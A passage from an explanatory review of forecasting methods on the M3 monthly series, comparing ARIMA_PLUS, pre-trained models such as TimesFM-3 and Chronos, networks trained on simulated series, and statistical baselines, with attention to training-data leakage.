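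Combining fewer types of network can also be enough. On the monthly series, DeepAR and the feed-forward network together have an sMAPE of 13.07%, the same as all four types combined. But the feed-forward network and the transformer together have a worse sMAPE, 13.85%, and a user would not know in advance which pair to choose. Combining all four is safer but takes more computation.

Companies with millions of series often need a method that takes much less computation. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, built by Google into its cloud database BigQuery, that forecasts each series separately. The program fills gaps in the data, removes holiday effects and isolated spikes, takes out the seasonal pattern and corrects for jumps in level. It then fits an automatic ARIMA model to the remaining trend and adds the seasonal and holiday effects back. Google's servers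 can forecast 100 million series this way in an hour and a half.

On the M3 monthly series, ARIMA_PLUS has an sMAPE of 15.56% and a MASE of 0.88. R's automatic ARIMA has the same MASE and a lower sMAPE, 14.98%, and Theta is better on both scores. ARIMA_PLUS has no accuracy advantage here, although Cheng and colleagues report that it outperformed established statistical and neural methods across 42 public data sets. Its extra steps are probably more useful for daily sales, which have holidays and missing days, than for monthly totals. Speed and convenience would be the reasons to use it on data like M3.

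### Pre-trained models and leakage

The developer of a pre-trained model trains one network on a large collection of series. The user then gives it the history of a new series and gets forecasts without fitting anything. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting, because the model is supposed to have had no training on the series it forecasts.

That condition is hard to guarantee on M3, because public time series archives include the M3 series. If the training collection overlaps with the test data, this leakage may cause the results to overstate the model's accuracy.

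Leakage is worst when the pre-training collection includes the test values, because the network may have memorised some of them. If the collection includes only the histories, the network has still been trained on earlier values of the same series. Related series can also leak information. A network that has learned how one industry's output fell during a recession has information about other industries in the same months that no forecaster had beforehand.

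Even a little memorisation could matter. A model that had memorised the test values of 29 monthly series (2%), but was otherwise exactly as accurate as Theta, would have an average sMAPE 0.28 points lower than Theta's. MAPA's lead over Theta is about the same size.

Overlap of some kind is common. According to Meyer and co-authors (2025), as quoted by Ebrahim and colleagues, researchers have used 401 data sets to evaluate 22 pre-trained models, and only about 6% of those data sets were absent from every model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. Very few data sets therefore allow a clean comparison of all 22 models, although a data set that one model trained on can still be a fair test of the others.

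Oreshkin and colleagues checked the documented training data of four models. Salesforce trained MOIRAI on the histories of the series in M3, M1, M4 and a tourism collection. According to their documentation, Amazon's Chronos, the 2024 version of Google's TimesFM and a smaller model called TTM-R2 were not trained on M3, although Chronos and TimesFM were trained on M4.

The documented training sources for the newer TimesFM-3 are a public pre-training collection, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series. The collection's developers excluded the test data of the GiftEval benchmark, which includes the M4 monthly series but not M3. Before using M3 to test TimesFM-3, a researcher would need to check whether the collection contains it.

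### Training on simulated series

A developer can avoid this problem by training a network only on artificial series. Oreshkin and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, did this in January 2026 with a simulator called SarSim0. It generates series from random numbers, so they cannot contain real observations such as the M3 test values.

The simulator, SarSim0, starts with a seasonal ARIMA model with random coefficients. Drawing these coefficients directly would usually produce useless series. For example, if each value is 1.1 times the previous one plus noise, the starting value grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. SarSim0 avoids this by randomly drawing the roots of the model's equation, which determine whether past shocks fade or grow, only from the range in which shocks fade. It then calculates the coefficients from the roots and sums the generated values to create trends and seasonal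 patterns.

The simulator then combines pairs of these series, so that a slow cycle can change the size of a faster one, and adds bursts of irregular noise. It generates series so quickly that the networks can train on about a billion of them without storing any. During training, the researchers hid random amounts of the early history to prepare the networks for short series such as those in M3.

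The networks were tested on M1, M3, M4 and the tourism collection together. The table shows some of the results and the documented overlap for each model.

| Model | M3 in training data | M4 in training data | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | Fitted to each history | Fitted to each history | 0.843 |
| N-BEATS trained on SarSim0 | No | No | 0.869 |
| PatchTST trained on SarSim0 | No | No | 0.877 |
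| Chronos-Base | No | Yes | 0.878 |
| TimesFM (2024) | No | Yes | 0.930 |
| MOIRAI-Large | Yes | Yes | 1.027 |
| TTM-R2 | No | No | 1.118 |

Automatic ARIMA has the lowest MASE in the comparison. N-BEATS and PatchTST, trained entirely on simulated data, do about as well as Chronos-Base, which had an advantage on M4. MOIRAI-Large was trained on all four collections and still did poorly, so training on a collection does not guarantee a good score on it.

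These figures are only weak evidence about the M3 monthly series, because the averages give larger data sets more weight. M4 supplies about 95% of the series and the M3 monthly set about 1.4%, so a model could do much better or worse on the M3 monthly set without visibly changing its average.

The "MASE" here also differs from the usual one. It is the sum of the absolute errors over all series in a data set, divided by the same sum for the seasonal naive forecast over the same test period. Series with large values therefore count for more, and the scores are not comparable with Theta's MASE of 0.86 on the M3 monthly series.

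The results also depend on the kind of data. On GiftEval, which includes web traffic, energy use and weather data, N-BEATS trained on SarSim0 scores 0.849, compared with 1.074 for automatic ARIMA. Oreshkin and colleagues note that ARIMA still performs very well on the M-competition series, so it is a particularly important benchmark for M3.

Training on simulated data rules out memorised answers, but developers can still adjust the simulator until networks trained on it do well on a familiar benchmark. The researchers tested for this by retraining N-BEATS on ten variants of the simulator, each with a new value for one of five settings. The average MASE stayed between 0.866 and 0.876, so the result does not seem to depend on careful tuning of the simulator. The simulator's main weakness is that it reproduces sudden shifts in level and isolated spikes poorly, and both occur in real monthly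 data.

### Pre-trained models on M4 and newer data

Ebrahim and colleagues used simulation for testing instead of training. In September 2026 they generated 7,200 series from nine known processes and compared TimesFM-3 with statistical programs over 12 months. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for every combination of process and history length. Each statistical program's error was at least 2.2 times that of the best method for at least one combination.

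Most of the statistical programs' largest failures came from histories with only two seasonal cycles. Every M3 monthly history has at least four. With that much data, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series from a seasonal ARIMA process, helped by the fact that the researchers gave the length of the seasonal cycle to the statistical programs but not to TimesFM-3.

They also tested the programs on 1,000 monthly series from M4. These results are evidence about M4, not M3, and the series are much longer, with a median history of 281 months. In a second run, the programs were given only the last 48 months, the length of the shortest M3 monthly histories. TiRex and Chronos-2 are recent pre-trained models, and FFORMA uses machine learning to weight the forecasts of several statistical methods.

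| 1,000 M4 monthly series | MASE, last 48 months | MASE, full history | MSIS at 80%, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | | 0.889 | |
| ES-RNN (M4 winner) | | 0.907 | |
| TiRex | 0.956 | 0.916 | 4.40 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 4.47 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.961 | 0.929 | 4.54 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.955 | 0.929 | 4.76 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.019 | 0.939 | 4.91 |
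| ETS | 0.996 | 0.966 | 4.98 |
| Theta | 1.011 | 1.006 | 5.36 |

TimesFM-3 scores 0.862 on the combined sMAPE and MASE measure that M4 used, level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018 (0.858 to 0.864). The four best entries, at 0.831 to 0.849, beat all the pre-trained models, but they were designed for this contest, while a pre-trained model works on these series without adjustment.

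With 48 months of history, the three pre-trained models beat each statistical program by 3% to 7%, but are level with the simple average of three programs. The same could well be true of the shorter M3 series. The pre-trained models have a clearer lead on intervals, with an MSIS 5% to 8% below that of the average. TimesFM-3 has a lower MSIS than the average even though its 80% intervals cover only 76% of the values.

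Leakage could have affected these results too. The original Chronos was trained on the M4 monthly histories, without the final 18 months, and Ebrahim and colleagues did not check the training data of Chronos-2 or TiRex. They therefore added a test on 101 monthly US economic series. Each program received 240 months of data up to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, which is after the documented training data of TimesFM-3 ends.

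| 101 US economic series | Mean MASE |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 |
| TiRex | 0.556 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 |

The differences between these four are not statistically significant. Much of TimesFM-3's higher mean comes from a few large misses, such as its forecasts that short-term interest rates would keep falling as they had in 2024. Its median MASE was 0.426, close to ARIMA's 0.411. With only 101 series, many of which respond to the same economy, the test could easily fail to detect a modest difference.
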